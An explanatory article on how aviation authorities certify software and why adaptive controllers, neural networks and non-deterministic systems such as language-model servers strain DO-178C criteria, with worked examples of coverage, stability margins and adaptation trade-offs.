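# Performance criteria for certifying non-deterministic systems alongside deterministic ones

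## What is certified, and what makes a system non-deterministic?

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the applicable safety requirements. An airliner must be certified before it may carry passengers, and because software now does much of the flying, certification must cover the software too. The established methods assume that engineers can write down correct behaviour in advance and check it before use, and that a program which passed a test last year will respond the same way next year.

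Some systems don't fit that assumption well. A flight controller might retune itself after wing damage, and a route planner that uses random numbers might choose differently each time it runs. In the US National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a committee of experts said the one critical challenge cutting across all the others was how to assure that aviation systems built on such software would raise safety rather than lower it. The committee proposed, among other things, research into new performance criteria for these systems, meaning measurable properties with pass limits.

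### From a hazard to an assurance level

On a fly-by-wire airliner, pilots move the control surfaces through computers. To control pitch, the pilot pulls the stick, sensors supply airspeed and attitude, and a program calculates how far to move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out an accepted way to assess such a function. The manufacturer first identifies what could go wrong and how severe the effect would be. Total loss of pitch control counts as catastrophic because it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A fault that left the aircraft controllable but significantly increased the crew's workload would count as major.

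Each severity class has a limit on how often a failure may occur. For a catastrophic failure, the limit is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the FAA accepts a calculated figure within a factor of three of that. Analysts calculate this average rate by dividing the number of occurrences they predict over the working lives of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 60,000 hours each would accumulate 6 × 10⁷ hours, so a failure at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times over the life of the fleet. This is consistent with the FAA's verbal version of the rule, that nobody should anticipate the failure happening to any aircraft of the type.

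The 10⁻⁹ figure is based on round guesses. In the 1960s the British authority, working on Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking the total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its probability, so a function like pitch control needs backups.

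Such probabilities are hard to estimate for software. An engineer can estimate how often a hydraulic pump breaks from the records of other pumps, but a program does not wear out. It fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. Testing every case could expose all such mistakes in a simple system, but a complex one has too many states to test or even list, and demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ by running the system would take an impractical number of hours. The FAA instead uses development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find and correct mistakes, with a rigour that depends on the severity of the possible failure.

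For airborne software, the FAA accepts the industry standard DO-178C, under which the developer should satisfy every objective attached to the software's assurance level. The level comes from the safety assessment of the whole system, as Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C*, a vendor's guide, explains. Put side by side, the FAA's classes and the DO-178C levels look like this:

| Severity | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Software level |
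|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

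Software whose failure could cause a total loss of pitch control would therefore ordinarily be level A. Its developers have to both verify and validate it. Verification checks that the program meets its specification. For example, if the specification requires the elevator to reach a commanded position within a tenth of a second, testers measure whether it does. Validation checks that the program and the specification serve the intended purpose in real use, such as whether a tenth of a second is quick enough for a landing in gusts. A program can pass verification and fail validation if the specification contains the wrong number.

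### Adaptive, non-deterministic, or both

The National Research Council committee defined an adaptive system as one that can modify its behaviour in response to its external environment. Such a system learns from real or simulated experience, so its response to a given set of inputs varies over time. The committee described a non-deterministic system as one that does not always respond in exactly the same way to identical inputs. It added that non-deterministic systems "may or may not be adaptive", and suspected that they might be harder to verify than adaptive ones.

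Whether a system is deterministic is independent of whether it is adaptive. At each step, a system with internal state *s* and input *x* produces an output, *y* = *h*(*s*, *x*), and moves to a new state, *s*′ = *g*(*s*, *x*). It is deterministic if *h* and *g* are ordinary functions, so that the same state and input always give the same result. It is adaptive if *s* includes settings that govern the system's own behaviour and *g* changes them in response to experience. These changes need not involve chance, so an adaptive system can be deterministic.

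Suppose the pitch controller multiplies the error in the nose's angle by a gain of 2.0, and its adaptation rule raises the gain to 2.6 after a spell of turbulence. An error of one degree used to move the elevator by 2.0 degrees and now moves it by 2.6, so the same input produces different outputs at different times. But if an engineer resets the controller and replays the entire flight exactly as recorded, the gain climbs to 2.6 again. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) noted that an adaptive system's output may be deterministic or not, and that only someone who knows the system's learning history can predict its performance. They found the two words so troublesome that they stopped using them after the opening pages.

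A non-deterministic system that does not adapt is just as easy to build. One example is a planner that tries randomly chosen routes and keeps the best, but whose program never changes.

Wilkinson and colleagues also ruled out some things that look like adaptation. A controller that looks up its gain in a table according to airspeed uses values its designers chose beforehand. A learned component, one trained on data, need not be adaptive in service, since its developers can freeze it when the design phase ends.

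### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation starts outside the program. Gusts differ from one approach to the next, and airspeed readings contain sensor noise and errors that calibration does not remove. The computer therefore receives slightly different inputs on two landings, even if the crew would say the conditions were the same. Conventional autopilots have always been subject to this variation. Wilkinson and colleagues treated a system as deterministic in practice if random effects cause no appreciable change in its observed behaviour, and filtering the sensor signal is often enough to achieve that.

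Timing inside the machine can make a system non-deterministic. When several threads of a program share memory, the order in which they read and write can differ from run to run, which sometimes changes the result. Designers can contain this variation. In a flight computer, which must issue its next command within a fixed time slot, the exact moment of each operation matters less than whether the whole computation finishes before the deadline. In parallel arithmetic, timing can change the order of addition, which can affect the sum because computers keep a limited number of digits. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

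Designers introduce other variation deliberately. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. Analyses such as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguish this intended randomness from the variation caused by arithmetic and server conditions, which remains when the temperature is zero.

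Learning during use produces a slower kind of change. Some systems adapt continuously and others only from time to time, but either way a unit may behave differently after a thousand flights than it did on the test bench. The learned settings are then an example of the last source, hidden state, which is any condition that affects the output and that the tester neither sets nor sees. If the pitch controller restarts in mid-flight and its gain drops back to 2.0, the aircraft handles differently than it did a minute before, and the pilot can see no cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) gives a more everyday example, from language-model servers that store their work on the opening of a request. Reusing the stored work changes how much the server computes in one pass, so the answer can differ from one computed afresh, even when the server handles a single request at a time.

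A frozen neural network can be deterministic. Training fixes its numerical weights, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the resulting network, in the ideal case, as a fixed function. For example, a network that takes a camera image of a runway and returns the aircraft's distance from the centreline will return the same distance every time, given the same image and the same arithmetic. Its behaviour is still hard to predict. Wilkinson and colleagues pointed out that the structure of a trained network bears little or no resemblance to the process it models, so the design cannot be traced back to the reasons for it. An engineer who has tested a conventional control law at 200 and 210 knots can use physics to argue about 205. Testing the network on one image reliably shows how it will handle that image, but determinism does not establish how far the result extends to the same runway in slightly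 different light.

### Repeatable for whom?

*Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)* (Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues, 2007) proposes a distinction between ideal and functional determinism. A system has ideal determinism if exactly repeating its inputs and starting conditions exactly repeats its outputs. It has functional determinism if its outputs repeat whenever its inputs and starting conditions match as closely as an observer can measure.

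Their example is an unmanned aircraft that turns right if an obstacle lies at zero degrees or more from its heading, and left otherwise. It turns right for an obstacle at +0.01° and left for one at −0.01°. An observer who can tell angles apart only to within a degree sees two identical encounters with opposite outcomes. The rule contains no randomness, but an air traffic controller could not use it to predict the next turn. The terms "deterministic" and "non-deterministic" are therefore not strict opposites. The aircraft is deterministic because the same state and input always give the same output, but it is also non-deterministic in the sense that matters to a tester, who sees different responses to inputs that look identical.

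Predictability is valuable in itself in shared airspace. If two aircraft meet head-on and each picks a side at random, they stay on a collision course half the time, so the rules require both pilots to turn right. Neidhoefer and colleagues used a simulation to show how a respectable algorithm can lose that predictability. They simulated five identical vehicles, four of which tried to cross a common collision point, using a potential field method, in which goals attract vehicles and obstacles repel them. Over four runs, with only a little noise in the starting positions, the vehicles started similarly but finished in drastically different ways. Under a second guidance method, they kept to one orderly pattern despite significant noise.

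Four runs show that the effect exists, but not how common it is. The accompanying flight test is weaker support than it first appears. An unmanned aircraft avoided a simulated hovering one by five different routes, each on command. This demonstrated control over the choice of route, but the test did not measure how repeatable any one route was. The paper also leaves open how small a change in input, and how large a change in output, should count. Someone has to choose those thresholds for each function and each observer, and once they do, functional determinism is itself a performance criterion.

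Language models are a well-measured example of the same split. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

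The server had not drawn any random numbers. It processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which in turn affects the last digits of the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) also explains that this can change the chosen token when the two top scores are nearly equal. Given the complete set of requests, the server is ideally deterministic. It is not functionally deterministic for a single user, who cannot see the other users' requests. When He and colleagues rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten arithmetic was slower. In a separate trial, a workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

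Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, had models judge whether documents for blood glucose meters met given requirements, a task closer to regulatory work. On one server, with the same model and the same 70 prompts, all 350 outputs matched across repeated runs when a safeguard against batch effects was on. With it off, the output varied on 58 prompts and the verdict itself on five. Suzuki also tried 14 commercial services, and none gave consistent output on every prompt. Eight rejected a temperature setting of zero, and four ignore it, according to their provider's documentation. One model's verdicts were the same in all five runs within each of two days, but one or two changed between the days, so testing on the first day alone would have missed the difference.

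Not all such variation matters. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical assistants, found that four of 12 test settings stopped giving repeatable outputs once other requests shared the server. Three different answers to an emergency triage prompt all named the same action but varied in wording and in the kind of shock given as the reason. On that prompt, the assistant would fail a criterion requiring identical text but pass one based only on the action.

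The source of the variation also determines what testers can learn by repeating a test. If the randomness is deliberate, they can estimate how often each response occurs. If the program is frozen and every hidden condition is held fixed, every repeat gives the same answer, so they learn nothing after the first few. If the output varies with server load, repeats on a quiet test server are a poor guide to how the system will behave on a busy one.

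### What the 2014 report asked for

The National Research Council committee wanted research to characterise and bound the behaviour of adaptive and non-deterministic systems over their whole life cycle. One task was to develop performance criteria "such as stability, robustness, and resilience", together with the operating envelope. For the pitch controller, stability means that the nose settles after a disturbance instead of swinging more and more widely. A stability margin is how far the real aircraft could differ from the designers' model before it stopped settling. Robustness means behaving acceptably despite uncertainties the designers know about, such as weight or gusts. Resilience is the ability to cope with events nobody anticipated. The envelope is the range of speeds, heights and other conditions within which all these claims hold.

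None of these properties requires a system to produce the same output twice. A controller whose gain is 2.0 on one flight and 2.6 on another can settle the nose within the limit on both, and a tester can check that it does. This makes such criteria attractive, but the committee set no limits for the properties it named. It also admitted elsewhere that certification specialists did not yet know which specific criteria to apply.

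The committee asked that the criteria serve "analysis and synthesis", so that designers and testers could both use them. Analysis determines whether a given system meets a criterion. For example, an engineer checks whether the nose settles in time at every permitted weight with the finished controller. Synthesis means designing a system to meet the criterion. Here the engineer uses the required settling time to work out which gains are allowed, and may then restrict the adaptation rule to that range. A property that testers can measure only on finished hardware is of limited help to designers, who need to know early which choices will satisfy it.

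The committee also wanted the same criteria to scale from basic flight performance through on-board decision-making to air traffic management, which would be difficult for a concept like the stability margin. It also wanted tools for weighing criteria against each other, because they can conflict. For example, a tight limit on the pitch controller's gain makes its behaviour easier to guarantee in ordinary flight but may leave it too little freedom to recover when part of the tail is missing.

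## Why are the criteria for deterministic software not enough?

Airborne software already has to meet the criteria of DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B. Neural networks and adaptive controllers need new criteria because they cannot meet all of the existing ones in a meaningful way. Many cause no trouble. Some are easy to meet but provide almost no evidence of safety, and a few are impossible to meet.

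### From requirement to code

Development under DO-178C follows a chain of documents. For a conventional pitch controller with a fixed gain, the system requirement might be that the aircraft holds whatever pitch the pilot commands. The software team turns this into high-level requirements, such as multiplying the pitch error by 2.0 and never commanding more than 20 degrees of elevator. It then refines these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code directly. A compiler then produces the executable code that runs on the aircraft.

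Reviewers must be able to trace the chain between requirements and code in both directions. They check that some code implements every requirement and that every piece of code serves a requirement, so that the program contains no unrequested functions. Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code. Some tests use normal inputs, and others use abnormal ones, such as an airspeed reading of minus 40 knots, to check whether the program handles them.

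Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program disconnects the autopilot if the pilot presses a button, or if two sensors disagree while the aircraft is below 1,000 feet. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

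| Button pressed | Sensors disagree | Below 1,000 feet | Autopilot disconnects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

The first two tests differ only in the button, the first and third only in the height, and the last two only in the sensors. If the tests leave some code unexercised, then a test or requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Checking for unexercised code is useful because the behaviour of a conventional program depends largely on its branches.

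These demands fare very differently when developers apply them to a frozen network that reads runway images and to a pitch controller that adjusts its own gain:

| Demand | Frozen network | Adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Version control and quality records | Works | Works |
| High-level requirements | Possible, but hard to complete | Possible, but hard to complete |
| Tracing requirements to code | Impossible for the learned weights | Possible, but shows little about learned behaviour |
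| Tests based on requirements | Work for the inputs tested | Work for the learned settings tested |
| Structural coverage | One test may achieve it; shows little | Achievable, but misses the learned settings |
| Worst-case computing time | Works | Harder to establish |

### What happens with a neural network

Suppose the network that estimates the distance from the centreline takes a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels and has 50 neurons in its middle layer. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights fixed in training, adds the products and passes the total through a simple function. The network has about 500,000 weights, but the program that runs it needs only a few dozen lines, mostly loops that multiply and add.

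Much of DO-178C applies unchanged to learned software. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, found that it can meet the objectives for planning, version control and quality assurance at any assurance level. Timing can even be easier than usual, because the network performs the same operations for every image.

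The team can also write high-level requirements, for example that the error must not exceed one metre, but it is hard to specify the conditions under which they must hold. US regulations require equipment to perform its intended function "under all foreseeable operating conditions". The *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research body, pointed out that these conditions could be infinite and might include rain, icing, dust, viewing angles and worn sensors. No engineer can specify how a runway looks in pixels under all of them, which is why the team trained a network. *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, 2021) listed as one of the known obstacles that the requirements are contained invisibly in the training data. If the data include few wet runways at dusk, a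 requirement is in effect missing, but a reviewer cannot find the omission by reading a document.

A reviewer can trace the loops in the code to a requirement to multiply and add, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that the traceability objectives are unachievable for a learned model. They also considered putting the weights in a separate data file, which DO-178C allows for a program's settings. But the developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which is practical for a short table of settings but infeasible for half a million interacting weights.

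Structural coverage has the opposite problem, because it is too easy to achieve. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. Every image passes through the same loops, so testing a second image adds no coverage. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) notes that the result for MC/DC depends on the function inside the neurons. If the neurons use tanh, a smooth curve with no branching, full coverage is trivial. ReLU has a branch because it replaces negative totals with zero. If testers count each ReLU neuron as a separate decision, 50 neurons have 2⁵⁰ possible on-off patterns, more than 10¹⁵, and full coverage becomes intractable.

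Researchers have tried to develop better coverage criteria for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output passes a threshold during the tests. According to *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a systematic review, the main criticism of this measure is that testers can reach high coverage without showing that the network is very resilient. It doesn't account for how strongly neurons fire or in what combinations. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes stricter criteria modelled on MC/DC, in which tests must show that each neuron in one layer can independently affect each neuron in the next. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that structural criteria are more likely than others to enter certification because they resemble the established ones.

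The resemblance between a neuron and a condition in ordinary code is partly superficial. Cheng and colleagues objected that a condition describes something about the world, such as being below 1,000 feet, while nobody assigns a meaning to an individual neuron. The measures are also unsettled. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that a leading criterion from 2023 breaks two basic rules: the order of the tests should not affect the score, and extra tests should never lower it. Because the criterion breaks the second rule, a developer who had to reach a minimum score could fail by running more tests.

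### What happens with an adaptive controller

The adaptive pitch controller looks more conventional. Its adaptation rule might be a few equations, which a programmer can write from a requirement and a reviewer can trace. But the controller is harder to test, because each test needs an expected result and the correct result depends on what the controller has learned. If the gain can adapt between 1.5 and 3.0, a pitch error of three degrees may correctly move the elevator by 4.5 to nine degrees.

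Wilkinson and colleagues went through the DO-178C objectives for an example adaptive flight controller and noted that it was deterministic if the tester fully defined its starting conditions, including the learned settings. A tester can therefore set a learned gain to 2.0 and predict the result exactly, but this tests only one of the infinitely many values the gain can take within its range. The tests could execute every line and every decision at 2.0 without trying 2.6, so full structural coverage would not show that the tests were complete.

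The study found that some objectives may be no harder to meet than usual, including following coding standards and keeping software components isolated. Worst-case demands on memory and computing time were harder to establish, because they could depend on what the controller had learned. It was also difficult to verify that system-level properties such as stability still held after engineers broke the requirements into smaller ones. The team ran short of resources and left part of its analysis unfinished, so its judgement that some objectives may be no harder is provisional.

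Stephen Jacklin, a NASA engineer, described two further problems in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008). One concerns redundancy, which DO-178B advised developers of safety-critical software to provide, preferably with two systems that calculate the same answer by different methods. If the two disagree, one of them is probably faulty. But two adaptive controllers might reach the same end state by different routes and disagree along the way, even though both are working.

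The other problem is that there may be no single correct set of weights to learn. Suppose a controller receives readings from two accelerometers on the same wing that always measure the same acceleration. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same output as weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Jacklin therefore thought it difficult to specify a general test of how far the learned weights were from the true ones. A tester can still examine the controller's behaviour as a whole, but this does not separately establish that it learns properly.

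### Where reviewers found the gaps

Jacklin grouped the contents of DO-178B into 25 topics and marked six as harder for adaptive systems:

- the performance requirements
- the software requirements, including those derived along the way
- the verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
- the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which a developer tells the authority how it intends to comply
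- the life-cycle data, meaning the records of development

The other 19 cover work such as describing the system, setting coding standards, managing versions and reporting problems. Jacklin considered this work just as difficult for conventional flight software. The last two on the list are harder partly because of the first four, and partly because nobody has established how to design and test an adaptive controller. Certification also requires a record of what failed, but engineers tend to tune controllers by trial and error in simulation and usually lose that record.

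The count of 19 out of 25 is less reassuring than it sounds because it gives a coding standard the same weight as the definition of acceptable performance. The division into topics was also Jacklin's own. He marked traceability as no harder, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues later found it difficult to show from a trace that an adaptive controller had all its intended behaviour and no other. These judgements are compatible because a developer can draw up a trace for an adaptive controller as for any other program, but the trace is weaker evidence.

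The criteria for deterministic software fall short mainly in how they deal with requirements. Jacklin observed that errors in a conventional controller's requirements usually arise because somebody left out a test condition or environment. With an adaptive controller, the engineers may have only a rough idea of what they require, and the usual measures, including those for stability, may not express it.

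*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) is a broader survey written for NASA by engineers at Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies. It sorts the intelligent and adaptive algorithms proposed for civil aviation by approach and identifies the certification gaps for each. According to the survey, current certification rests on the idea that developers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation.

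Sorting systems by algorithm makes sense because they violate that idea in different ways. The runway network has no complete specification. The adaptive controller may have a precise one, but its settings keep changing after verification. A planner that uses random numbers may give a different answer when a tester repeats the test. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly concluded that judging which DO-178C objectives apply is extremely difficult for adaptive systems in general, but possible for a specific one.

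SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns from a joint committee with its European counterpart EUROCAE, was a step towards the later guidance specific to machine learning. It assessed whether existing software, hardware and system standards were compatible with typical machine-learning development, and outlined what a new standard would need. Dmitriev and colleagues remarked that it identified gaps without detailing specific objectives.

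### Why not test every case?

If the internal evidence is weak, a tester might try to check every input instead. With *k* parameters and *m* values for each, this takes *m*ᵏ runs. Jacklin's example has three parameters with five values each, which takes 5³ = 125 runs (the paper gives 243, which is 3⁵). Ten parameters with ten values each would take 10¹⁰ runs, or about 317 years at one run per second. The runway image has 10,000 pixels, and if each can be any of 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

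An adaptive controller adds its learned settings to the list of parameters. If its response also varies at random, the tester must repeat each case *r* times, for a total of *r* × *m*ᵏ runs. Even these runs cover only the chosen values, not the gaps between them. Using fewer values makes the gaps larger, and Jacklin thought leaving large parts of the range unexplored would be unacceptable for certification.

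Conventional software also has too many possible inputs to test them all. Testers therefore divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and test a few members of each. If the program's only decision about height is whether the aircraft is below 1,000 feet, a tester can reasonably expect it to treat 400 and 600 feet alike, and will pay most attention to 999 and 1,000. The requirements and the branches visible in the code justify this grouping. Testers of a neural network have no such grounds for assuming that two similar images belong in the same class. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted something like equivalence classes for the learned settings of an adaptive controller, but wrote that no technique for this was known. The National Research Council committee also judged that DO-178B's laborious examination and testing of every logic path would not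 scale to the extremely complex software in some advanced autonomous systems.

Testers can reduce the number of test cases by covering combinations of only a few conditions at a time. Cheng and colleagues considered driving scenes described by 20 conditions, such as weather and landscape, with three values each. There are 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 possible scenes but only 1,710 pairs of values, and each scene covers 190 pairs, so testing every pair is feasible. But a network that fails only on a wet road, at dusk, with a partly hidden pedestrian could pass a test set that covered every pair, because the set might not include a scene that combines all three. The method also depends on experts choosing the right 20 conditions.

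The National Research Council committee suggested judging adaptive and non-deterministic systems by whether they consistently produce acceptable outcomes over a representative set of conditions, even if individual results are not repeatable. It warned that a statistical evaluation might still be inadequate for autonomous systems.

### Could developers simply meet the existing objectives?

Some developers think no separate criteria are necessary. According to Jacklin, they argued that the usual methods could satisfy every DO-178B guideline for adaptive software. The argument is stronger for a frozen network because it is deterministic in the ideal case, its tests are repeatable, and its code is short and simple.

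Dmitriev and colleagues worked out how such a case could work. Engineers train the network before software development begins and hand over the model as the low-level requirements. Programmers then write code that computes exactly what the model prescribes, much as they already do with control laws designed in modelling tools. Testers check the program against conventional written requirements at a higher level than the model. At level D, the standard's objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, so nobody has to trace or review the weights. They conclude that a frozen network can meet every level D objective.

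This result is useful for minor functions and does not need new regulations, but a level D failure only slightly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's work. The approach works because DO-178C omits the objectives that are hardest to meet at that level. From level C upwards, reviewers have to verify the low-level requirements and show that the tests cover them, and Dmitriev and colleagues considered such coverage impossible to demonstrate for a learned model. AVSI had also judged that existing tools and processes could not be used to certify safety-critical systems with embedded learned models.

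Even if a team met the level A objectives for the program that runs the runway network, proving that every multiplication was correct and that the code contained nothing unnecessary, the network could still mistake a taxiway for a runway. The program would still have met its specification, because the weights are the specification. The team would have verified the program without validating it. Determinism would only ensure that the network repeated the mistake on the same image.

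Jacklin similarly replied to the developers that a team can write documents stating an adaptive controller's requirements and test methods, but DO-178B provides no metrics for judging whether they are adequate. That decision falls to the FAA and the engineers it designates, who had no precedent at the time because the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system. In *Safety Cases for Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby raised the same difficulty about standards in general. They usually define the evidence a developer must produce but leave the claims and arguments implicit, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence meets the intent. He asked whether MC/DC coverage was evidence of good testing or of good requirements. For ordinary code it can be some of both, but for a network that reaches full coverage with one image, it is evidence of neither.

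The developers are right that much of the existing process can stay. Wilkinson and colleagues thought DO-178C and its supplements promising for adaptive systems, provided that engineers first wrote complete, verifiable requirements for the whole system and relied more on analysis and simulation than on testing. For the pitch controller, such a requirement might be that the nose settles within five seconds at every gain the adaptation rule permits. An engineer could try to verify this for all those gains at once, without predicting which one the controller will use. Wilkinson and colleagues still had no way to measure how much of the range of learned settings the combined tests, analyses and simulations had covered.

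## Which criteria suit a controller that adapts while it runs?

Stability margins are good performance criteria for a pitch controller with a fixed gain, but engineers calculate them on the assumption that the gain stays constant. For an adaptive controller, engineers have to replace some of these margins and find new ways to measure others.

### Margins for a fixed gain

A very simple aircraft model shows the problem. Let *x* be the rate at which the nose is pitching, in degrees per second, *u* the effect of the elevator and *r* the rate the pilot commands. Suppose *x*′ = *ax* + *u*, where *x*′ is the rate of change of *x* and *a* = 1. Without control, the aircraft is unstable, and any small pitching motion grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. The controller applies *u* = −*kx* + *r* with a fixed gain *k* = 2. This gives *x*′ = −*x* + *r*, so a disturbance shrinks by the same factor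 every second.

The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. This loop is stable whenever *k* is greater than 1, so the gain can fall by half. It can also rise without limit in the idealised model, but not with a real elevator.

The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that would make an oscillation in the control loop continue indefinitely. When the elevator moves up and down in a steady wave, the aircraft pitches in response, and the controller turns that motion into a new elevator command. This command is also a wave, but it usually differs in size and timing. At one frequency, the two waves are the same size, and enough extra lag would make the new wave keep the old one going. In this loop, that frequency is one cycle every 3.6 seconds, and the phase margin is 60°, a sixth of a cycle.

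The time-delay margin is the same allowance expressed in seconds. Here it is a sixth of 3.6 seconds, or 0.60 seconds, so the sensors, computer and actuators could together add almost that much delay before the nose swung without settling.

### When the gain moves

In the adaptive version, the controller sets *k* itself. The designers give it a reference model, *x*ₘ′ = −*x*ₘ + *r*, which describes how they want the aircraft to respond. The tracking error is *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ, and the controller updates its gain by the rule *k*′ = γ*ex*, where the constant γ is the adaptation rate. If the nose pitches up faster than the model, *e* and *x* are both positive, so the controller strengthens its feedback. A gain of 2 would make the aircraft match the model exactly, but the controller has to find that value through these updates.

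Jacklin argued that gain and phase margins have no meaning for an adaptive controller, because the system is never constant. He thought engineers could still calculate them in flight during steady periods, or in simulation at a series of frozen points. But the frozen values can be too low or too high. Suppose damage leaves the elevator with 40% of its normal effect. With *k* frozen at 2, the effective gain is 0.8 and the aircraft diverges. The adaptive controller would raise *k* until the aircraft was stable again, so the frozen gain margin understates how much loss of elevator effect the controller can tolerate. The frozen figure for delay, 0.60 seconds, is too high, as the calculation below shows.

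NASA drew up an initial set of metrics for adaptive control in 2009. Nguyen (2018), a NASA researcher, writes in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that the set covered stability margin, performance during transients, steady-state error and limits on the control action. Nguyen adds that such metrics must be theoretically rigorous, easy for engineers to use, and validated by simulations and flight tests. Five criteria look most useful for the pitch controller. The limits in the last column are only illustrations.

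| Criterion | What engineers measure | Possible pass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time-delay margin | Extra delay at which the response stops settling | At least 0.1 seconds |
| Transient error bound | Largest gap between aircraft and model during learning | No more than 1 degree per second |
| Convergence time | Time until the error stays within a tolerance | 5 seconds |
| Distance to failure | Smallest combined change in the aircraft's properties that causes a failure | At least 30% in each property |
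| Recovery after damage | Time to return to stated limits after a stated failure | 10 seconds after losing half the elevator's effect |

The time-delay margin is an older criterion that still applies to an adaptive controller, because it does not require a constant gain. An engineer can find the margin by running a simulation with the controller still learning and increasing the delay until the response no longer settles. The result depends on the flight condition, the pilot's commands and what the controller has already learned, so a single value won't hold for the whole flight.

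### One controller, two conflicting criteria

To find out how large the tracking error can become, engineers use a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They look for a quantity, rather like energy, that is positive whenever the system is away from its target and never increases. For the pitch controller, this one works:

*V* = *e*²/2 + (*k* − 2)²/(2γ)

Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives *e*′ = −*e* − (*k* − 2)*x*. The rate of change of *V* is then

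*V*′ = *ee*′ + (*k* − 2)*k*′/γ = −*e*² − (*k* − 2)*ex* + (*k* − 2)*ex* = −*e*²

The update rule makes the last two terms cancel, leaving −*e*², which is never positive, so *V* never increases. If the controller starts with *e* = 0 and *k* = 0, *V* starts at 2/γ. Since *e*²/2 is at most *V*, |*e*| can never exceed 2/√γ. Raising γ from 1 to 100 lowers this limit from 2 degrees per second to 0.2.

The delay margin, by contrast, shrinks as γ increases. Suppose the pilot holds a command of one degree per second and the controller has settled at *x* = 1 and *k* = 2. Engineers can treat the system as linear for small deviations from that point. The learning rule adds up past errors, so the controller reacts to their total as well as to the present pitch rate. In standard loop notation, the loop is (2*s* + γ)/(*s*(*s* − 1)). The returning wave is the same size as the original at a frequency ω that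 satisfies ω⁴ − 3ω² − γ² = 0. The delay margin is the phase margin at that frequency, in radians, divided by ω. For γ = 1, ω is 1.82 radians per second and the phase margin is 46°, or 0.80 radians, so the delay margin is 0.44 seconds. For γ = 100, ω is 10.1 radians per second and the phase margin is 5.7°, so the delay margin is 0.01 seconds.

| Adaptation rate γ | Ceiling on error (degrees per second) | Time for small swings to shrink to 5% | Delay margin |
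|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6 seconds | 0.44 seconds |
| 10 | 0.63 | 6 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 100 | 0.20 | 6 seconds | 0.01 seconds |

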